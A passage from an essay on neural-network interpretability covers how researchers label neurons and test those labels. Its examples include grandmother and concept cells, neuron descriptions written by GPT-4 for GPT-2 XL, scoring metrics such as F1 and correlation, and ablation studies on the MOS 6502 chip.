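Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activities with those from a simpler question about the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "Simba". Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each chosen group. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each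 enough to change the preferred answer.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

This is a different kind of non-uniqueness, because "not both" and "neither" are different contents for the same unit. Two separate groups could both carry "Simba" without conflict, just as any of Akakhievitch's 18,000 neurons could stand for a mother. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses two related problems. It suggests restricting the permitted explanations if too many fit the same data, and using more targeted interventions if several mechanisms in the network can each produce the same behaviour.

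Yavuz also warns about labels that rest on interventions alone. In another model, he found 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting their activities to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their activities with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the activities were nearly the same for every question. An interpreter who only switched these neurons off while the model named the capital of France might have labelled them "Paris", though nothing in the experiment supports that label.

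### Can relations among units fix their contents?

If a larger web of relations between neurons leaves fewer possible labels for each one, a large enough web might leave only one. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this with networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output units, one per digit. He shuffled these units and asked whether someone could work out which unit stood for which digit from the network's connections alone.

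For each pair of output units, he calculated how similar their incoming connections were. This gave a ten-by-ten table for each network. He averaged the tables of five networks whose units he could identify, and then tried all 3,628,800 ways of ordering the units of a new network to find the one that brought its table closest to the average.

| Training | Output units identified correctly |
|---|---|
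| None (random weights) | 12% |
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |

Guessing would give 10%. *Dropout* switches off random units at each training step, which discourages a network from relying on any one of them. Both kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well, so performance alone does not determine how clearly the connections identify a unit.

The method's performance also depended on the number of units. With only two output units, it did no better than guessing, even for networks trained with dropout, because the similarity of A to B is the same as the similarity of B to A, which leaves the two interchangeable. Performance relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig included more units. As with coded messages, each unit in a larger pattern may have relations to the others that distinguish it.

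Lässig concludes that the relations completely determine what each unit represents, at least in this experiment. But the method needed five networks whose units he had already identified. The tables alone show that a unit has the same place in its network as the "3" units have in theirs, but not that this place has anything to do with the number three. If we had labelled the "3" units "teapot" in all five reference networks, the method would have given that label to the matching units in the new networks with 100% accuracy.

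Lässig anticipates the complaint that his method relies on an external decoder, and answers that it discovers structure in the networks instead of imposing a convention. He adds that it also works between networks with different numbers and sizes of hidden layers. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the match is arbitrary, but it doesn't explain where the labels come from. The experiment suggests that relations can be rich enough to rule out every *rearrangement* of a given list of labels, but that the list itself has to come from something other than those relations.

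### Are simpler mappings better?

Instead of adding relations, an interpreter could be stricter about how contents correspond to activities. Some restriction is necessary. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that if we allow any translation at all, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. They also found nearly perfect matches in experiments on networks with random weights, where the translation itself must have produced those matches.

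A natural restriction is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, because later units add up weighted inputs and can easily use information that lies along a direction. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations if we have reason to think the network represents the relevant contents linearly. Otherwise, they think we have to trade accuracy against complexity.

Even linear translations can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them pick out a "parasite", a combination of causally unrelated features that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. In one case, the search found a false route by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. A linear search would also miss the real variable if the network represented it non-linearly.

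Preferring the simplest or smallest explanation does not always leave just one, either. Méloux and colleagues report that it did not in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a quite different account. In the case of the glasses, the two readings are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity could never decide between them.

Geiger and colleagues propose a better way to test an interpretation, by checking whether it predicts what the system will do with new kinds of input. Suppose a child has passed the test with shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying that she compares "same" with "same", we should expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows too. If she fails, the state we labelled "same" meant at most "same face". Success on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues found that their very flexible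 translations also worked on test data they had not been fitted to.

This test can also distinguish between the two labels for G. Suppose an engineer copies G, without H, into a new system that opens a safe for the grandmother. Her sister will often be able to open it too. Someone who had labelled G "grandmother or her sister" would expect this, while someone who had labelled it "grandmother" would expect the system to work apart from the odd mistake.

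### Accepting several interpretations

Some ambiguity may survive all these tests, and perhaps we should accept it. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which Méloux and colleagues mention as theories that posit different things but make identical predictions. They point out that someone who wants only to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

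*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a more exact definition of equivalence, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two networks, Sun and Toneva make altered copies of each by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task. They then check whether a network's internal activities are more similar to those of its own altered copy than to those of the other network. The two networks score 1 if the network's own copy is the closer match only half the time, and 0 if it always is.

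They tested this on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its members. Networks that used the same method scored high. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting methods. They also compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

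We can use the method without saying what the shared interpretation is, which makes it useful for large networks that nobody can label by hand. For the same reason, we can't use it to choose a unit's label. Sun and Toneva could show that two households' systems recognise grandmothers in the same way without deciding whether G means "grandmother" or "grandmother or her sister".

It is less clear how often different interpretations of one network are equivalent in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs used to search for circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different parts that did the same job. An interpreter could accept all of these without contradicting herself. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a researcher could reasonably make when analysing a network, and found that the resulting circuits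 were not interchangeable. Someone who wants to keep several interpretations therefore has to check, case by case, that they agree about whatever she plans to use them for. The two labels for G agree as long as G and H stay together, but not once the engineer builds the safe.

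## When a label should be revised, and when revision only protects it

If several labels fit a unit about equally well, a researcher can pick one as a working hypothesis and change it when it fails. But a researcher who can always change the label can also protect it from any evidence. If G fires at a neighbour, we can add the neighbour to the label, and if it then fires at a teapot, we can add the teapot.

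Researchers can revise a label in at least four ways: they can change it, restrict it to some context, assign it to a group of units, or stop saying that the unit represents anything. A realist will usually see the revision as correcting an error, while a follower of Egan will usually see it as choosing a better tool. Both need the revised version to have consequences they can check.

| Revision | Example for G | What it predicts |
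|---|---|---|
| Change the label | "Relative of her generation" instead of "grandmother" | G will fire at relatives it has not yet seen |
| Narrow it to a context | "Grandmother, in good light" | G will fire at the sister only in poor light |
| Move it to a group | G and 15 other units represent her together | These 16 units identify her better than 16 random ones |
| Give up talk of representation | G is only a step in a calculation | No label will predict G's effects better than a description of its connections |

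Revising a label can be an honest response to evidence. A revision merely protects the label if it explains away the failure that prompted it and makes no new prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, "grandmother, in good light" is a useful label if the experimenter defines good light in advance and then tests the neuron in it. If she instead calls the light poor whenever the neuron responds to the wrong person or fails to respond to the grandmother, no result could count against the label.

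### Edge detectors that estimated curvature

Konorski built his pyramids on cells in the visual cortex that respond best to lines at a particular angle. Many researchers assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, pointed out that most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars or edges, yet boundaries take up only a small part of most images. If the cells only detected boundaries, few of them would be useful at any one time.

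They illustrated another possibility with a network that Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) had described in *Network model of shape-from-shading*. The network used the shading in an image to estimate how a surface curves. At each point, a surface curves most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. A cylinder, for example, curves most around its circumference and not at all along its length. The network had to estimate both curvatures, and the direction of the greater one, wherever the light came from. Its inputs were modeled on the spot cells of the lateral geniculate body, and Lehky and Sejnowski trained it on many images of simple curved surfaces.

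After training, the units in the middle layer responded best to bars and edges at particular angles, though nobody had designed them to. They were much like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. When tested with bars of light, even the output units resembled a known type of cortical cell, which responds best to bars with a visible end. Someone who only recorded from the middle layer would have labelled its units edge detectors, but the network used them to estimate curvature, not to find boundaries.

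Churchland and Sejnowski conclude that we can't infer a unit's function from its *receptive field*, the pattern of input that makes it respond. We also need its *projective field*, the units it drives and its effects on them. We can look up the projective field in a simulated network, but in a brain we have to infer it from the next stage of processing.

This doesn't show that cells in the visual cortex measure curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski knew what their network was for because they chose its task, which nobody can do for a brain. Churchland and Sejnowski suggest testing the cells with pictures of curved surfaces. The label "edge detector" was partly right. The units do respond to changes in brightness at a certain angle, and this is still the best short description of when they are active. The mistake was to infer that they detect the boundary of an object. A good revision would keep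 the description of the response and add what the network uses it for, as in "change in brightness at this angle, used to estimate curvature". This revision also makes a new prediction, that removing such units will disturb the network's estimates of curvature.

### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Looking at a unit's effects can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answers. In a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, they removed one at a time and tested whether three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start.

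Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered for one or two games. Some were necessary for only one, so by the usual logic of such experiments the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to circuits with simple, general jobs, such as adding two binary digits, and are not specific to any game.

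Testing only three games is part of the problem. Suppose one program in five needs a certain general-purpose part. The chance that exactly one of three games needs it is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or 38%, so more than a third of such parts would seem specific to one game. With 20 games, only about 6% would. A researcher who has labelled a transistor "Donkey Kong" can therefore test the label by running more games without it. If another game also stops, the label was wrong, and adding that game to the label would only postpone the next failure.

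A better revision is to stop describing single transistors in terms of games. An engineer explains the chip using larger parts, such as registers, which briefly hold numbers. A register can hold the number 37, although no single transistor in it stands for 37. Jonas and Kording also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been doing only one thing, such as repeating the same sum.

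They admit that the comparison with brains has limits, because the parts of a large mammal's brain are much more specialised than those of the chip. Damage that affects only one ability may therefore be better evidence in a brain, but its strength still depends on which other abilities the researchers tested. Likewise, suppressing the Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B left the model's knowledge of Trump intact, but we can't tell from that alone whether it affected the model's knowledge of other politicians.

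### A neuron with three apparent meanings

A label can also fail because the researcher looked at only one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example. The researchers gave BERT, a language model from 2018, about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in a given collection.

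On Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had only the Quora questions would have thought "song meanings" was the obvious label.

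To find out how common this was, two annotators examined sets of ten sentences. Some sets came from 25 randomly chosen neurons, others from random directions in the space of activities, and others contained sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not how the team had selected it.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
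|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% |

The random directions did as well as the neurons, so a clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most is very weak evidence that the neuron means anything. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so what those sentences have in common can change from one collection to another. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

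The rotation argument makes this result less surprising, because the study's "neurons" were 768 positions in the list of numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence.

Narrowing the label to "song meanings, on Quora" would save it, and the narrower label may well be true, but nearly every random direction would have received a similar one. The narrower label is informative about neuron 221 only if the neuron also picks out song questions among *new* Quora questions, and does so better than random directions do. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. They found some directions along which a word became steadily more or less common, and think that a few of these patterns hold for text in general, while others hold only within one collection.

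Some neurons may be less prone to this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that make a language model more likely to produce a particular next token. It argues that their behaviour should depend less on context, and reports that their most activating examples came from at least two parts of a large mixed collection of text. That is a small number, and the paper notes that a neuron might still reach its highest activity in only one kind of text. Still, labelling a neuron by what it drives seems a good idea, because its outgoing connections stay the same whichever texts the researcher chooses.

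### Testing labels written by a language model

People can't check hundreds of thousands of labels by eye. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. To score each label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity on ten pieces of text, five from among those that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activity.

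Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8, a score that only 0.6% of neurons had reached. For each label, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that it covered, and put these into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other words that made the neuron fire. On average, the neurons fired at 64% of what their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of what made the neurons fire. The mean F1 was 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday, did not respond to "Thursday" in another, and fired during a sentence about Philadelphia.

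Labels this poor could get high scores because the original test rarely included the cases that would have exposed them. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron fires only at "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a text containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", a random sample of five texts has about a 0.5% chance of including such a text.

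The team then tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers in the way their labels implied. Suppose a neuron's label is "years", and the model is completing "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replaced the neuron's activity with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron tells the model which year to use, the answer should change to 2001. They ran tests of this kind on groups of neurons labelled for numbers, verbs, times and places. Except in the case of numbers, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the relevant words did much better, but it took hundreds of them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. (The entity cells that Yona and colleagues later found suggest that this is not true of every model.)

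One response is to label groups of neurons instead of single neurons. Huang and colleagues also tried this in their tests of when neurons fire. They trained a simple decoder on the activities of several neurons with similar labels, and another on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons in the group | F1, neurons chosen by label | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
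| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Larger groups of neurons fit their labels better, but with 16 neurons almost any group fits. Huang and colleagues suggest that a group of that size already contains most of the relevant neurons. A decoder given more activities can probably also find almost anything in them. In either case, an F1 of 0.73 is weak evidence that these 16 neurons in particular represent the concept.

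Churchland and Sejnowski describe a more convincing reason to move a label to a group. NETtalk was a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. Its makers trained it repeatedly from new random weights, and individual units responded to quite different things in different versions. But the patterns across all the middle units grouped the letters and their sounds in similar ways each time, more so for vowels than for consonants. A label for one of these patterns would therefore apply in every version, unlike a label for a single unit.

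A vaguely worded label can survive almost any result without being revised. More than 30% of the labels from GPT-4 contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron fires at "lasagne", we can count that as a success, and if it doesn't, we can say lasagne isn't closely enough related to pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in something like a programming language, in which the label itself defines what it covers.

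### Scores that overlook bad labels

Even with clear labels and suitable texts, a researcher can choose a score that doesn't get worse when the label is wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores, including those from 19 earlier studies, with two checks. They started with a label known to be right for a neuron. In the *missing labels* check, they randomly removed half of the inputs it covered, which made it too narrow. In the *extra labels* check, they added random inputs until it covered twice as many, which made it too broad. A usable score should get worse in each check, and they required this in over 90% of cases, for both real and idealised neurons.

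| Score | Notices a label that is too narrow | Notices a label that is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Hits / firings | Yes | No |
| Hits / positives | No | Yes |
| Accuracy (share of all inputs the label gets right) | No | No |
| Correlation, half of the sample from the most active inputs | Mostly | No |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | Yes | Yes |
| F1 | Yes | Yes |

(Both Huang's and Oikarinen's teams call the first of these scores "recall" and the second "precision", the reverse of the terms used for G, because they treat the label as a prediction of the firing. F1 is the same either way.)

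Perhaps the most common test of a label is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This measures hits divided by firings. It can't distinguish "pet" from "animal" for a neuron that fires only at cats and dogs, because they are all animals. Bills and colleagues used the half-and-half sample, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this sample explains why labels with such high scores did so badly in Huang's test.

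Accuracy is a poor measure of a label because most neurons are silent most of the time. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label covers exactly those 10. If we add 10 wrong inputs to the label, its accuracy drops only from 100% to 99.9%, while its F1 drops from 1 to about 0.67.

Besides correlation and F1, three other scores passed: intersection over union, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall at every possible threshold. Intersection over union divides the hits by the number of inputs that the label covers or at which the neuron fires, and it always ranks labels in the same order as F1. The researchers also compared the scores on neurons whose functions they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. Correlation was best at picking out the right labels, followed by cosine similarity, AUPRC and F1. The team suggests that F1 did less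 well because it counts only whether a neuron fires, not how strongly. They advise using a score that passes both checks and testing a label on data that wasn't used to write it. They don't claim that passing the checks is enough to make a score reliable.

These scores measure only when a neuron is active, so none of them would have revealed that Lehky and Sejnowski's edge detectors served to estimate curvature. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that need increasingly strong evidence. Observing a unit can show that its activity correlates with something, and intervening on it can show what difference it makes across a set of inputs. A claim about what *would* have happened on a particular occasion needs stronger evidence than either. The claim that G misled the system about a certain picture of the sister is of this third kind, because it implies that the system would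 have got that picture right if G had been silent. In an artificial network, the experimenter can run the same picture again with G switched off, but the result may not hold for other pictures.

### New pictures for unit G

Suppose the experimenter shows the system 20 new pictures of other relatives of the grandmother's generation, and G fires at 8 of them. G has now fired at 33 of 120 inputs in total. The first 100 inputs included no relatives of that generation except the grandmother and her sister, so the labels "relative of her generation" and "grandmother or her sister" fit those inputs equally well.

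| Label | Positives now | Hits now | F1 before | F1 now | Inputs it gets wrong now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 20 | 17 | 0.76 | 34/53 = 0.64 | 19 |
| Grandmother or her sister | 30 | 23 | 0.84 | 46/63 = 0.73 | 17 |
| Relative of her generation | 50 | 31 | 0.84 | 62/83 = 0.75 | 21 |

"Relative of her generation" now has the highest F1, but this is a poor reason to adopt it. If G had fired at 7 of the new pictures instead of 8, "grandmother or her sister" would still have scored higher, 0.74 to 0.73. The broader label is also wrong about more inputs than either of the others. Its F1 is highest because it has more hits, which raise the score.

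If she cares only about fit, she will keep revising the label. She might notice that G fired at 7 of the 9 new relatives who wear glasses and at only 1 of the 11 who don't. The label "the grandmother, her sister, or another relative of their generation with glasses" covers 39 inputs, and G fired at 30 of them, so its F1 is 60/72, or 0.83. If she also adds the two pictures of women outside the family at which G fired, F1 rises to 64/74, or 0.86. A list of all 33 inputs at which G fired scores a perfect 1, but she can't use it to predict how G will respond to new inputs.

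She can avoid this by testing each new label on new pictures. She writes down the label about glasses, then shows pictures of 20 more relatives, half of them with glasses. If G fires at eight of those with glasses and none of the others, she was right to mention glasses. If it fires at four of each, the pattern in the earlier pictures was probably a coincidence. If she then changes the label again, she needs more new pictures to test it, because she used these to revise it.

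She can also count a label's length against it. This extends the test based on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, in which a label has to shorten the record of G's firing. The full record now takes 120 bits, one for each input, and each exception to a label still takes 7.

| Label | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 19 | 133 |
| Grandmother or her sister | 17 | 119 |
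| Relative of her generation | 21 | 147 |
| The grandmother, her sister, or another relative of their generation with glasses | 12 | 84 |

The earlier calculation ignored the cost of the label itself, but now it matters. The label about glasses saves 36 bits. If each word costs 10 bits, which is enough to choose from 1,024 words, 36 bits pay for only three words, and the label is much longer than that. It may still be worth having eventually, because she pays for the words only once, while the savings grow with each new batch of pictures that it predicts well. The list of 33 inputs never pays for itself. It has no exceptions, but stating it takes 33 × 7 = 231 bits, almost twice as many as the record it is supposed to shorten. (There are more efficient ways to list exceptions. They would reduce the numbers in the table but leave the labels in the same order.)

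The remaining safeguard is for her to write down what she expects to happen before she silences G. If the system uses G as a sign of any relative of that generation, silencing G should make it worse at recognising the 20 relatives. If it uses G as a sign of the grandmother, G's firings at these relatives are mistakes, and the system should do as well as before or better. Suppose it names 11 of them correctly with G working and 18 with G silenced. Then the prediction based on "grandmother" was right, although that label has the lowest F1 of the three.

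Without a written prediction, someone who prefers "relative of her generation" could say afterwards that other units took over when G fell silent. That can happen in any experiment that removes selective neurons. But it is a further claim about the network, and the experimenter can test it by silencing those units too. If the person making it can't say which units took over, the claim only protects the label.

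### When to give up a whole scheme of labels

Besides deciding when to revise one unit's label, researchers sometimes have to ask whether to stop looking for units with a certain kind of label. Barwich thinks they should stop looking for grandmother cells, and describes the idea as a failure that science can learn from.

She argues that scientists rarely disprove a concept outright, and that most failed concepts fade away once other explanations prove more useful. She doesn't claim that anyone has refuted the grandmother cell. It began as a metaphor, and she argues that nobody turned it into a precise scientific term or explained how such a cell would come to respond as it does. The idea survived partly because it lacked a competing explanation. She quotes Hubel and Wiesel, who wrote in 1979 that they doubted such a cell existed but had "no good alternative to offer".

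Barwich now sees sparse coding, combined with learning by association, as an alternative. In this account, small groups of neurons respond to a familiar person and to other things the patient has learned to connect with that person. This fits the finding that some cells that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A strict grandmother cell should not respond to both. Localists can call the response to Kudrow partial activation, or change the label to "*Friends*", but they would be explaining the result after the fact, whereas someone who believes in learned associations would have expected something like it.

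Barwich also accuses Roy of protecting the idea by adjusting its definition to fit new observations while leaving out those that don't fit. The charge has some force, because Roy uses the term so broadly that it is difficult to think of a selective cell that wouldn't count as evidence for grandmother cells. But one of the findings she thinks he ignores seems to support him. When researchers showed patients an image that blended Bill Clinton with George Bush, the neurons' responses depended more on which person the patients reported seeing than on the image itself. Barwich takes this as evidence against explaining such cells by the stimulus alone. A localist could welcome the finding, because a cell that stands for Clinton should respond when the patient thinks she sees him. It also provides a natural case of misrepresentation, in which the cell fires because the patient has mistaken Bush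 for Clinton.

In a 2020 commentary, Roy replied that Barwich was wrong to contrast grandmother cells with the cells found in patients. Researchers call the cells in patients *concept cells*, which respond to a person in pictures, writing and speech. Grandmother cells were supposed to do the same, so he thinks the two are identical, and that a cell that connects a face with a voice must have learned the association. He is right that the idea of a grandmother cell never ruled out learning by association. Barwich's distinction concerns how a cell came to respond to a person, while a label describes only what the cell stands for.

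Roy's other main argument is weaker. He says that, by definition, we can't assign a meaning to a single neuron in a population code. Since researchers do assign meanings to concept cells, he concludes that these cells can't belong to a population code, even a sparse one. But whether we can interpret a cell alone is a separate question from whether the rest of the brain uses its activity alone. A cell could respond mainly to Clinton, so that a researcher can label it, while later stages identify Clinton only from the pattern across many such cells. Roy's definition makes that impossible, so no recording could count against his argument. A researcher protects a label in the same way when she refuses to say what would show it to be wrong.

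Barwich's standard has the opposite weakness, because it is hard to say what would show that she was wrong. She says that treating the grandmother cell as a failure is a method, not a claim about what exists, and that it doesn't rule out finding such cells in future. The method can still be useful because it directs attention to questions that researchers neglected under the old idea. For example, she suggests that researchers who asked which cells respond to an object neglected how the brain separates the object from its background.

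It seems reasonable to give up a scheme when its defenders can keep it only by explaining each new result afterwards, and a rival would have predicted those results. Repeated failures of individual labels are not enough, since the scheme may be sound and the labels careless. A scheme can also be given up for some models and kept for others. The search for entity cells succeeded far more often in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, so someone who studies Llama or Mistral has good reason to look for groups of neurons instead, even if single cells remain a sensible place to start in Qwen.
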